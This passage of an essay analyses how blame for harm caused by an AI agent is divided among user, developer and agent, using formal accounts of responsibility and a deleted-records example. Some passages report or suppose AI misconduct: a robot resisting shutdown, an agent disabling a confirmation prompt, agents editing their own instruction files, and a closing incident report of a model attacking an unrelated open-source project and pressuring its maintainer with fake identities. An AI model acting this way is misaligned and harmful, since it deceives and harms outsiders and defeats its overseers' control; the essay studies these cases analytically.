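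Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility do not fully capture this view of blame either. They stay at 1 when the developer splits into two companies but fall when parties make each other redundant. If two snipers fire and either shot would have killed, each has a degree of ½, so a sniper could halve his degree by bringing a second sniper. Chockler and Halpern say their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, which moral judgments require. The degree is best read as measuring how much the outcome depended on a choice.

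The choice between degrees and shares also affects how much care people take. Suppose the records are worth $10,000 and a check costs $1,000. Given what the user and the developer did, a check lowers the expected loss by 0.19 × $10,000 = $1,900, so it is worth the money. If whoever runs the agent must pay the agent's Shapley share of the expected loss, checking saves them only 0.0665 × $10,000 = $665, and they will skip it. Charging each party for the full difference its choice made, given what the others did, would correct this, but the three charges would total $5,700 for an expected loss of $2,000.

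## Knowledge, intention and blame

The measures in the previous section do not distinguish a user who exposed the folder on purpose from one who did not know the agent could delete anything. Few people would blame the two equally, even though they contributed equally to the loss. Besides causation, an account of blame has to include what each party believed before it acted, and often what it was trying to do.

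### Expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is the average of a choice's degree of responsibility over the situations the party thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely the party thought each one was.

Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has live bullets and the other nine have blanks, but no marksman knows which he has. They all shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the live one, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who is certain that he has blanks has a degree of blame of 0 even if his bullets are live, and one who is certain that he has live bullets has a degree of blame of 1 even if he has blanks and did not cause the death. The degree of blame is therefore how much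 responsibility a party should have expected to have, whether or not the party caused the harm.

In the deleted-records case, the degrees of blame are 0.2 for the user, 0.19 for the agent and 0.18 for the developer. For an investigator who knows that the folder was in use, they rise to 1, 0.95 and 0.9, the probabilities of causation given earlier.

Another example from Chockler and Halpern shows how these two viewpoints fit together. Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises his neighbor Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent. A cold costs Glenn $300, so the spraying costs him $30 on average. If Glenn does catch a cold, the probability that he would have avoided it without the spraying is 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. If Joe had 100 such neighbors, about 30 would catch colds, and paying each of them $100 would cost him $3,000, which equals the expected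 cost of his spraying to all 100 neighbors at $30 each.

### The cost of a precaution

The degree of blame does not account for what the agent would have had to sacrifice to make a safer choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing and Tom died. Bob's choice raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, yet we do not normally blame him.

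Their measure of blameworthiness compares what the party did with each alternative. It starts with δ, the amount by which the alternative would have lowered the probability of the harm, and reduces it according to the alternative's extra cost:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

The extra cost is 0 if the alternative cost no more than what the party did. N is a number greater than the cost of any available action, and a larger N gives cost less weight. If there are several alternatives, the party's blameworthiness is the highest value calculated for any of them.

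Suppose read-only access would have placed a burden of 5 units on the user, who would have had to clear the storage by hand. A check would have placed a burden of 0.5 on the agent in time, and confirmation would have placed a burden of 1 on the developer in customer complaints.

| Party | Reduction in risk (δ) | Extra cost | Blameworthiness, N = 10 | Blameworthiness, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
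| User | 0.20 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.190 |
| Agent | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.189 |
| Developer | 0.18 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.178 |

The user is the most blameworthy party if we ignore costs, but the least blameworthy by a wide margin when N is 10. The user ranks last whenever N is below 41 and first whenever it is above about 90. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to depend on the situation and admit that how much costs reduce blame is somewhat subjective. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still rank the parties differently. The comparison also assumes that one unit of cost means the same for a company, a person and a program. It is hard to assign a cost to a check by an AI agent, unless we count the delay to its user.

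Failing to take a low-cost precaution that usually works can make someone more blameworthy than failing to take a higher-cost one that always works. With N at 10, if the user could have made a backup that works nine times in ten, at a cost of 1, the user's blameworthiness would rise from 0.10 to 0.16. The excuse that read-only access would have defeated the purpose of the task does not apply to a backup.

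The measure takes everyone else's behavior as given, so it can assign almost no blame to any individual. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, fish stocks will collapse if more than a couple of fishermen fail to limit their catch. If each fisherman has good reason to expect the others to overfish, his own restraint would make almost no difference, so his blameworthiness is close to 0. The group's blameworthiness is close to 1 because the fishermen could have saved the stocks together. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using Chockler and Halpern's degrees to divide the group's blame, but they do not work out how.

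The nightly script from the section on causation raises the same problem. If all three parties knew that the script would delete the folder anyway, nothing they did changed the probability of the loss, so each has a blameworthiness of 0. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of blame fall only by half, to 0.1 for the user, 0.095 for the agent and 0.09 for the developer.

### When ignorance is an excuse

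Now suppose the user believed that the agent always checks a folder before deleting it. Write access then seemed to carry a risk of only 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the user's blameworthiness before costs is 0.01 instead of 0.20. If the user thought there was a 10 percent chance that the agent would skip the check, the figure rises to 0.029.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not think a party's own beliefs are always the right ones to use. Someone who drives after several beers may sincerely believe an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may sincerely believe a drug is safe for a patient with a heart condition because he was too lazy to read the warning. In such cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the party should have had. According to Chockler and Halpern, legal theories have considered three states of belief relevant: what the party believed before acting, what it should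 have believed then, and what it believed afterward.

What the user should have believed depends on the information available. If the instructions said that the agent does not always check, the figure of 0.20 seems right. If the developer advertised that it always checks, the user's belief was reasonable and 0.01 is fairer, but the developer is then also responsible for the false advertising.

The hardest case is a user who never read the instructions. Not reading them was also a choice, so the same measure applies. Suppose the user thought there was a 10 percent chance that the agent would skip the check, and would have granted read-only access after reading that it might. By the user's own estimate, reading accurate instructions would have lowered the risk from 0.029 to 0.009, so the blameworthiness of not reading them is only 0.02. The same overconfidence about the agent that keeps this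 figure low also makes reading the instructions seem pointless, so we need a standard that does not come from the user's own beliefs.

One possible standard is what a normal person would have believed. *A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes* (Broersen, 2014) distinguishes the actual probability of harm, the probability the party believed, and the risk that a normal or average person would take. The normal-person standard has a familiar meaning for users and developers, but it is unclear whether an AI agent should be compared with a careful human administrator, with other AI agents, or with the same agent on its better runs.

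The developer, by contrast, did not know what any particular user and agent would do. With the even odds assumed earlier for write access and for checks, turning confirmation on would have lowered the risk by about 0.047 per run, not 0.18. But the developer's choice affects every run, and over 1,000 runs, leaving confirmation off would lead to about 47 extra losses. The developer's failing can therefore be serious even if its score for one loss is low.

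### The chance of harm and the chance of causing it

Beckers objects to relying only on the probability of the harm. Besides control and causation, he requires the party to have believed that it could have avoided being responsible by doing something else. This condition is circular until someone specifies what avoiding responsibility requires. Braham and van Hees take it to mean making it less likely that one *causes* the outcome, while Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take it to mean making the outcome itself less likely.

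Usually the same action does both, but Beckers describes a case in which no single action can. A bomb has three detonators and two switches, each controlled by a different assassin. Detonator 1 works if only switch 1 is on, detonator 2 works if only switch 2 is on, and detonator 3 works whenever switch 1 is on. The second assassin believes there is a 0.6 probability that the first will turn on switch 1. He turns on switch 2, which guarantees an explosion. The first assassin leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes through detonator 2.

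The second assassin raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, but lowered the probability that he would be a cause of it from 0.6 to 0.4. With switch 2 on, he is a cause only if switch 1 is off. If he had left switch 2 off, he would have been a cause if switch 1 was on, because both detonator 1 and detonator 3 could then have worked. Braham and van Hees's condition therefore excuses him for making sure that the bomb went off. Beckers concludes that the probability of the outcome matters more.

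He does not think it is all that matters, however. If every member of a firing squad is certain that the others will kill the prisoner, no member changes the probability of death, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition makes nobody responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable. Under his own definition, a party that caused an outcome is responsible if it believed that some alternative would have had one of these effects:

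- It would have made the outcome less likely.
- It would have left the outcome equally likely, but made it less likely that the party caused it.

A user who knew about the nightly script is therefore responsible for the loss. Read-only access would have left the risk at 0.2, but the user's choice would not have been a cause. The second effect matters only when the probabilities are exactly equal, which has a strange consequence. Suppose that a marksman who refuses to shoot will be replaced by a slightly better one. By shooting, he lowers the prisoner's chance of dying from 1 to 0.99. Every alternative would have made the death more likely, so he is not responsible for killing the prisoner. Few people who object to the verdict on the original firing squad will accept this one.

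Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. He compares the party's action with the alternative that makes the outcome least likely. If several alternatives tie, he uses the one least likely to cause the outcome. The degree is the difference in the probability of the outcome plus α times any increase in the probability of causing it, where α is a weight the analyst chooses. The user who knew about the script has a degree of 0 + α × 0.2. If α is ½, this is 0.1, the same as Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame.

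### Kinds of responsibility

Stit logicians usually treat knowledge and intention as conditions that a party either meets or does not. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) combines three categories of responsibility with an active and a passive form. The categories come from Broersen, who derived them from the kinds of *mens rea*, or guilty mind, in criminal law.

| Category | Active | Passive |
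|---|---|---|
| Causal | The party guaranteed the outcome | The outcome happened and the party did not prevent it |
| Informational | The party knew that it was guaranteeing the outcome | The outcome happened and the party knew that it was not making sure to prevent it |
| Motivational | The party knew this and also intended it | The party knew this and also intended not to prevent the outcome |

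In every case, the party must also have had an option that would have prevented the outcome for certain. For informational and motivational responsibility, it must have been able to prevent the outcome *knowingly*. With K for "the party knows that", passive informational responsibility is

φ ∧ K¬[α]¬φ ∧ ◇K[α]¬φ

In stit logic, a party knows something if it is true in every situation that the party cannot distinguish from the actual one. Motivational responsibility implies informational responsibility, which implies causal responsibility. The active form of each implies the passive form.

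If the folder's use is left to chance, a user who understood the two kinds of access has passive informational responsibility for the loss, because the user knew that a loss could happen with write access and that read-only access would have prevented it. Believing that the agent always checks reduced the user's blameworthiness from 0.20 to 0.01, but the user still has this kind of responsibility as long as they knew that a check can fail.

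The AI agent has any of the kinds of responsibility in the table only if it could have left the folder alone. If it could, it has active causal responsibility at the moment of deletion. But it has no informational responsibility, because as far as it knew, the folder might have been unused and deleting it harmless. A party that knows there is a one-in-five chance of harm does not know that it is causing harm, but it is not innocently ignorant either. Lawyers call this recklessness, which is hard to represent in a logic that treats knowledge as all or nothing.

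### Duties and beliefs

Whether an action deserves blame also depends on what the party ought to have done. Ramírez Abarca distinguishes two duties. A party has an *objective* duty to do something if all its best actions, given how things really are, include doing it. It has a *subjective* duty to do something if all its best actions, judged across every situation it cannot rule out, include doing it. One action is subjectively better than another only if it is at least as good in all those situations and better in at least one. The two duties give four levels of blame for failing to act, with level 1 the most serious. The examples in the table concern an agent's duty to leave a folder alone.

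| Level | Objective duty | Subjective duty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | The folder is in use, and the agent knows it |
| 2 | No | Yes | The folder is unused and storage is plentiful, but the agent cannot rule out that the folder is in use |
| 3 | Yes | No | The folder is in use and storage is short, but the agent cannot tell whether the folder is in use |
| 4 | No | No | The folder is unused and storage is plentiful, and the agent knows both facts |

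Within a level, blame is low if the party has only causal responsibility, higher if it also has informational responsibility, and highest if it has motivational responsibility as well. Level 2 carries more blame than level 3, so ignoring a duty one could recognize is worse than breaking one that was hidden.

The deleted-records case is at level 3. Deleting is better if the folder is unused and worse if it is in use, so neither option is at least as good as the other in every situation. Judging the agent by this comparison alone seems too lenient, because a sensible agent would also consider how likely each situation is. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) therefore defines a belief-based duty to choose the action with the highest expected value.

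Their example comes from the film *The Verdict*. An anesthetic is safe only if the patient has not eaten for at least eight hours. The patient ate a full meal an hour before arriving at the hospital, but the chart contains a mistake, so the anesthetist gives the anesthetic and the patient dies. Giving the anesthetic successfully has a value of 1, withholding it has a value of 0, and the patient's death has a value of −1.

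Objectively, she should have withheld the anesthetic. She had no subjective duty either way, because she could not rule out either situation. But she believed the chart, and if she was 90 percent sure that the patient's stomach was empty, giving the anesthetic had an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so she had a duty to give it given her beliefs. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen regard this as a good reason to excuse her for causing the death.

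The excuse depends heavily on the value assigned to death. If it is −1, she should give the anesthetic even if she is only 51 percent sure. If it is −100, she would have to be more than 99 percent sure, and at 90 percent she would have a duty to withhold it. She could perhaps also have asked the patient, but the example leaves out that option.

By the same calculation, the AI agent has a duty to check, which it lacks at level 3. A check lowers the probability of loss by 0.19, so the agent should check whenever the records are worth more than about 5.3 times the cost of checking. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) adds this third duty to the other two, which produces eight combinations instead of four.

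A classification of this kind can distinguish intended harm from carelessness where a single number does not. Someone who shoots at a distant enemy with a 0.1 chance of a hit and someone who drives carelessly with a 0.1 chance of killing a pedestrian may have the same blameworthiness on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, although only the shooter was trying to kill. The classification also suggests different remedies, since a party that lacked information needs better information, while one that knew the danger and went ahead needs a different incentive or less power. However, it cannot distinguish a user who knowingly accepted a risk of 0.01 from one who knowingly accepted a risk of 0.2.

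### Moral luck

The same three choices would do no harm in about 80 of 100 runs. Philosophers call it *moral luck* when people are judged differently because of results they did not control.

Broersen compares two men who each drink ten beers, reach a blood alcohol level of 0.15 percent, and drive home carefully, knowing the risk. The police stop one of them and fine him 300 euros. The other fatally hits someone crossing the road, and a court convicts him of involuntary manslaughter. In Broersen's model, each driver believes that he has a 0.4 chance of being stopped and a 0.1 chance of hitting someone. Neither is attempting to hit anyone, because a different choice would have made that more likely, but both are negligent.

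Broersen writes a moral prohibition on taking a risk of at least k as

□([α xstit≥k]φ → [α xstit≥1]Viol)

where Viol means that someone has broken the moral code. Any choice with a high enough risk of φ breaks the code for certain, even if φ does not happen. Both drivers have therefore done equal wrong, and so has a third who gets home safely. A legal prohibition, in contrast, has a violation only in the outcomes where φ occurs. Broersen concludes that there is no moral luck in the results of actions, only legal luck, and that people believe in moral luck because the law has influenced their moral views.

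He simplifies the legal definition into one that covers only choices *certain* to lead to φ. Unlike the original, this version would not apply to a driver with a 0.1 chance of hitting someone, so the two are not equivalent, as he says they are. His argument requires only the original definition.

Broersen defines moral violations in a way that excludes moral luck, so the logic does not prove that moral luck is an illusion. The argument rests on his explanation of why the law treats the drivers differently. A court can never be certain that two people took the same risk, so a worse result raises the suspicion that the risk was greater. The law also has to regulate a whole society, and a fine of 300 euros for killing someone would send the wrong signal to others. Both reasons are plausible, and neither implies that the driver who killed someone was a worse person. The first reason is weaker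 for an AI agent, since one can often rerun it under the same conditions and measure how often it takes the risk.

Broersen acknowledges the philosopher Thomas Nagel's reply that denying luck in results only moves the problem to a deeper level, because chance also affects which temptations people meet and what characters they have. An agent that never encounters a folder with a misleading name may have a clean record only because of the tasks it received.

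Accounts that require causation make responsibility depend partly on luck. Under Beckers's definition, nobody is responsible for a loss in the 80 harmless runs, because no loss occurred. This is compatible with Broersen's view if we distinguish how much blame a party deserves from what it deserves blame *for*. The parties were equally careless in all 100 runs, but they destroyed someone's records in only 20 of them.

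### What an AI agent intended

Applying these accounts to an AI agent requires a way to establish what it intended and believed, whether or not it can deserve blame. One approach is to define intention by how a party would behave in different circumstances.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that a party intends to affect something if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that thing. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, and Sibella is at the same table. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it could not affect Rufus, but he would have planted it even if it could not affect Sibella, so he intends to kill only Rufus.

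This simple test fails if Louis wants both of them dead and either death would be reason enough. He would still plant the bomb if it could not affect Rufus, or if it could not affect Sibella, so by this test he would intend neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest *set* of results that would remove his reason to act if they were already guaranteed.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, argue that this definition still allows a party to intend results that it does not believe it can influence. Under their own basic definition, a party intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the party, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would not have started the fire if he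 had been sure to get the money anyway, so he intended to collect the money. He would still have started it if the car had been sure to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. But he knew that the car would burn. Informational responsibility is useful here because it applies to harms that a party foresees without wanting them.

The definition also covers the steps of a plan. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to resist, because it would not resist if it were certain to stay on anyway. Similarly, an AI agent that disables a confirmation prompt to finish its task intends to disable it, even if it intends no harm.

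In the deleted-records case, the agent intended to free the storage if it would have left the folder alone when the storage was going to be freed anyway. It did not intend to lose the records if it would still have deleted the folder when the records were going to be lost anyway but the folder still took up space.

Ward and colleagues define intention in two ways, one based on the party's own beliefs and goals and the other only on how its behavior changes when its circumstances do. They use the behavioral version to infer the intentions of language models and of agents trained by rewards. The two versions are equivalent only if the party also chooses optimally in the changed circumstances and changes its behavior only when it gains from the change. An agent that deletes unused-looking folders out of something like habit would continue even if there were plenty of storage, so the behavioral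 test would fail to detect its original purpose. The definition also covers only a single decision, though that can be the choice of an entire policy. Ward and colleagues leave models with several separate decisions to future work.

*Intention quotients* measure the evidence for an intention on a scale from 0 to 1. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines the quotient by comparing the probability that an agent's policy leads to an outcome with the lowest and highest probabilities that any available policy would give:

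quotient = (actual − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

If the agent could only check or not check, the probability of losing the records was 0.01 if it checked and 0.2 if it didn't. It didn't check, so the quotient is 0.19/0.19, or 1, which looks like the strongest possible evidence that it meant to destroy the records. If it also had an option that was certain to destroy records in use, the highest probability would be 1, and the quotient would fall to 0.19/0.99, or about 0.19. According to the thesis, a high value in a single situation may have other explanations. An agent's passing up a clear opportunity to do more damage is better evidence about its intentions than the quotient for one careless deletion.

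### What an AI agent believed

All these tests require separating an agent's goals from its beliefs. An agent may delete a folder because it does not care about the records in it or because it is wrongly confident that nobody uses them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so its behavior fits many combinations of the two. In conversation, a model's statements are its only actions, so if it contradicts itself, it is not obvious which statement reflects its belief.

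Agents that use tools provide more evidence, because their actions can conflict with what they say. For example, an agent might search the system for programs that depend on a folder, find one, and then report that the folder was unused. Its trace would be strong evidence that it had the information, and some evidence that it believed the folder was in use.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether it is useful to describe a model as having beliefs. They infer a single hidden quantity from the model's outputs, interpret it as the model's degree of belief, and check whether it predicts responses to new prompts. They find that the description is useful for highly capable models, and that outputs generally become easier to predict from this quantity as capability increases.

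A measured degree of belief could replace the assumed 0.2 in the deleted-records case, but it would not be enough to determine how blameworthy the agent's choice was. If the agent put the chance that the folder was in use at only 0.01, the blameworthiness of skipping the check would fall from 0.19 to less than 0.01 before costs, so an overconfident agent would seem almost blameless. As with the doctor who did not read the warning, blame also depends on what the agent should have believed, given the information it had and what it could easily have found out.

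## Whether an AI agent can be responsible, and who answers if it cannot

The calculations so far treat the AI agent as a party like any other. In the deleted-records case, its Shapley share is 33 percent. But a program has no money to pay damages and may have no capacity for guilt, and many philosophers think it makes no sense to blame one. If they are right, either people bear the agent's share of the blame or nobody does.

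### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody is responsible for some of the things that learning machines do. His argument has four premises:

- **Control.** People are responsible for a machine's behavior only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict what it will do.
- **Learning.** A learning machine acts on what it has acquired from data and experience, not only on rules that a programmer wrote.
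- **Unpredictability.** As a result, neither its maker nor its operator can predict some of its acts, even in principle, so neither controls them.
- **No blame for the machine.** The machine itself is not a fit target for blame.

If such an act causes harm, it follows that nobody is to blame.

Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning while in use. Developers usually fix a language model's parameters before release, but its behavior still depends on files, messages and stored notes that developers never see. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiments, agents could even edit the files that held their own operating instructions.

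The deleted-records case has no such gap. The developer could know that about one run in five would end in a loss, even without being able to predict which folder the agent would delete. The argument for a gap is more convincing if the agent does something no tester has ever seen, such as freeing up storage by canceling the customer's storage contract, because it is hard to say what anyone should have done to anticipate that.

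Unlike Matthias's problem, the problem of many hands can arise even when people make every decision and each decision is easy to predict. Suppose one employee issues a powerful access token without knowing that an AI agent will find it, and another starts the agent without knowing that the token exists. If the agent uses the token and causes harm, both employees contributed, but neither knew enough to deserve much blame, although the company as a whole had all the relevant information. The company can avoid this by making one person responsible for knowing what its agents can access. That would not solve Matthias's problem, because this person could not predict the machine's behavior either.

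### Four gaps

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that having no one to blame is only one of four problems. The examples in the table are variations on the deleted-records case.

| Gap | Who is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would delete anything |
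| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own conduct to the people affected | The user cannot explain to a colleague why the agent they relied on chose that folder |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | The records belonged to a city office, which cannot tell residents why they are gone |
| Active responsibility | Someone who recognizes a duty to prevent harm and can fulfill it | The developer and the user each think that preventing losses is the other's job |

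These gaps need different remedies. A complete trace might let the city office explain what happened without making anyone culpable. Dividing duties clearly might prevent the loss, even though it explains nothing.

### Doubts about the gap

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) divide the debate into "fatalists" such as Matthias, who think the responsibility gap cannot be closed, and "deflationists" such as Peter Königs, who think it is not a real problem. Others look for a constructive answer.

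Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) rejects the premise that people are responsible only for what they can control and predict. Holding someone responsible can mean blaming them, but it can also mean asking for their reasons or expecting them to put things right. If a gentle dog suddenly bites a child, the owner could not have predicted it, but we still expect the owner to apologize, explain and keep the dog on a leash. We can expect the same of a company whose agent does something unforeseen.

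This reply identifies someone who must answer for the harm, which is often what the victim most needs. But Matthias asked whether anyone deserves blame, and the reply does not show that anyone does. For example, a dog owner who took every reasonable precaution owes an apology for harm the dog causes, but is not guilty of anything.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Königs challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they matter. One can develop this challenge into a dilemma. People who choose to release a system that nobody can fully predict knowingly take a risk. If the risk was unreasonable, they are to blame for taking it, so Matthias was wrong to infer from the system's unpredictability that nobody is responsible. If the risk was reasonable, the harm was an accident, and it is not strange for an accident to be nobody's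 fault.

The dilemma seems to mean that responsibility gaps are rare, because most harms come from either careless risks or acceptable ones. But an accident caused by an agent still differs from a lightning strike, because a company profits from every run of its agent, including the runs that go wrong. That is a good reason to make the company pay even for accidents.

### Systems that cannot answer to norms

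Some philosophers accept that the machine is not a fit target for blame but hold that people remain responsible even when it becomes unpredictable. On this view the machine is an instrument, and the people who trusted it with work that requires judgment must answer for the result. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues in detail for treating language models this way.

Sarma compares a witness with a courtroom recording. Both may produce the same true sentence, but only the witness has an obligation to tell the truth and the capacity to meet or break it. Sarma thinks this capacity has two parts. An agent must treat some boundaries as absolute instead of weighing them against other goals, and it must stop when it is about to cross one, even if continuing seems likely to produce the best result. For example, a pilot stops relying on instruments that contradict each other,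 while an autopilot keeps calculating from them.

According to Sarma, the usual way of training language models rules out both parts. Human raters rank the model's answers, a second model learns to turn those rankings into a single score, and further training pushes the first model toward higher scores. Accuracy, politeness and safety all count toward that score, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another.

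The argument is weakest in its step from training to the finished model. The score guides training, but a finished model does not normally compute it before each action. Natural selection also works by a single measure, reproductive success, and it produced people who refuse to break certain promises whatever they are offered. The software around a model can also impose absolute limits, such as read-only access. Sarma would reply that such limits are rules, which cover only the cases their writers anticipated, while norms also apply to new cases. That distinction is fair, but whether a trained model respects a norm in new cases is then an empirical question.

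Even if only people can answer for the harm, one still has to decide which people. There are several ways to remove the AI agent from the Shapley calculation for the deleted records.

| Treatment of the agent's failure to check | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer inherits the agent's share | 36% | 64% |
| The developer counts as having made both choices | 50% | 50% |
| The failure is a fixed fact that nobody could change | 55% | 45% |

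Treating the failure as a fixed fact makes sense only if the developer could not have built an agent that checks. Otherwise it lets the developer benefit from the agent's poor design. Attributing both choices to the developer avoids this, but the developer's share still falls from 64 to 50 percent, only because the number of parties drops from three to two.

### A minimal standard of agency

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), argue that a machine can be morally accountable without being responsible. They call something an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which it does so. They consider such an agent accountable because it can be a source of moral harm and people can correct, disconnect or delete it. In their view, responsibility would also require the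 agent to have intentions and other mental states.

Many AI agents meet this standard, but it is too low to justify blame. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's stricter account of moral responsibility requires a party's actions to respond to reasons, including moral ones. *Agents of Chaos* gives some grounds to doubt that current systems meet this requirement. The agents in that study could send email and manage files on their own, but did not reliably recognize when a task was beyond them and they should defer to their owner. The study uses the word "responsibility" only for people and institutions.

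One objection to blaming AI agents is that companies would use them as scapegoats. This is a serious danger if responsibility is a fixed total divided between the agent and its developer. If it is not, an agent could be responsible without its developer being any less responsible.

### Responsibility for a gap

In logical models, responsibility gaps can appear even when no learning machine is involved. Suppose three managers vote at the same time on whether to stop making backups, and all vote yes. If a party is responsible only when it could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did, no manager is responsible, since the other two votes would have been enough to pass the decision. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2026) mention two ways to deal with such cases. One is to hold the group responsible, and the other is to ask whether someone is responsible for the fact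 that nobody is responsible.

This second-order responsibility matters when the managers vote in turn. Suppose the first two vote yes, which is enough to stop the backups. The second manager could not have saved the backups alone, because the third might have voted yes. But if the second had voted no, the third would have had the deciding vote and been responsible for any decision to stop the backups. The second manager could therefore have made sure that somebody was responsible, and so is responsible for the gap. The first manager is also responsible for it, because a no from the first would have let the second save the backups by also voting no.

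If the managers vote simultaneously, no manager has second-order responsibility, because none could have prevented the decision alone or given another manager the power to prevent it. Nor does any manager have third-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the lack of anyone responsible at the first two levels.

Jiang and Naumov analyze how much computation it takes to decide whether responsibility up to a given order closes the gap. Checking every case directly soon becomes impractical, because twenty parties with two options each can produce more than a million combinations of choices, and each further order requires checking again who could have ruled out the gap.

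The idea also applies to software. Suppose the user in the deleted-records case has no alternative to write access, but always recognizes a folder in use when asked to confirm its deletion. With confirmation off, nobody could have guaranteed the records' safety. The developer could not have done so even by turning confirmation on, because a user can approve a deletion after recognizing the danger. But with confirmation on, the user could have stopped the deletion and would have been responsible for approving it. The developer is therefore responsible for the gap in responsibility. If users sometimes miss the problem through bad luck, as in the original case, the gap remains even with confirmation on, because confirmation no longer guarantees that someone is responsible.

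The definition can also encourage developers to shift blame to users. A developer avoids second-order responsibility by adding a confirmation box, even if they know that most users click through it without reading it.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga prove a theorem about when it is impossible to divide responsibility properly. They represent responsibility as shares and require four things of any division:

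- **Attributability.** A party has a share only if its action changed the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability.** A party's share is no greater than the probability of the outcome, given its action and what it knew.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one party's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents influence one another. For each AI agent in such a loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the probability that the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. The other measures how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Call the smallest product *a*, and let *k* be the number of parties in the smallest loop. No division meets all four requirements if

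a > 1 − 1/k

In their proof, Tibebu and Shemtaga first argue that there are some outcomes no party in the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − *a*. Each party's share of responsibility is then at most 1 − *a*, and the total for *k* parties is at most *k*(1 − *a*). For example, if three parties form a loop and *a* is 0.72, each can have a share of at most 0.28 and the total is at most 0.84, so at least 0.16 of the responsibility belongs to nobody. They confirmed their predictions on 3,000 simulated systems, but these came from the same model as the proof, so they test the derivation and not whether the model fits real deployments.

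The argument depends largely on the foreseeability requirement, which is implausible. It is reasonable to require that a party could foresee the risk, but not to cap the party's share of responsibility at the probability of the harm. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, fires at someone and kills him. Under the requirement, the man's share is at most 1/6. Nobody else did anything, so at least 5/6 of the responsibility belongs to nobody, although the case involves no AI agent and no loop. The case of the deleted records has the same problem. If each of the three parties foresees a loss with a probability of 0.2, their shares add up to at most 0.6.

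The claim about foresight is also doubtful. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner, even without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, a developer may know the likely outcome of an agent's steps without being able to predict the steps themselves.

Some of the theorem's other assumptions fit real deployments poorly. It applies only to outcomes that no one outside the loop can affect, but developers usually affect the outcome through their choice of the agent's training and default settings, even if they take no part in the run. The theorem also assumes that the parties' reactions to one another settle into a stable pattern, but an agent can delete a database with a single call, before any such pattern forms. The theorem does not apply to the deleted-records case, because the developer, the user and the agent act in a chain, not in a loop.

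The result shows that we cannot always assign responsibility for the whole of a harm while limiting each party's share to what it could foresee, though both aims are attractive. When assigning blame, it seems better to keep the limit and accept that part of a bad outcome was chance. Compensation seems better if it covers the whole harm, even when some parties must pay for more than they could foresee, because the victim's loss is the same however unlikely it was.

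### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to obtain protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

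In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the exercise and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, so the parties have to answer for an attempted attack and the risk it created rather than for a loss.

AISI controlled the conditions of the test. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behavior. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and no system monitored the runs in real time. AISI's position was similar to that of the user who grants write access, because the attack could not have happened without internet access.

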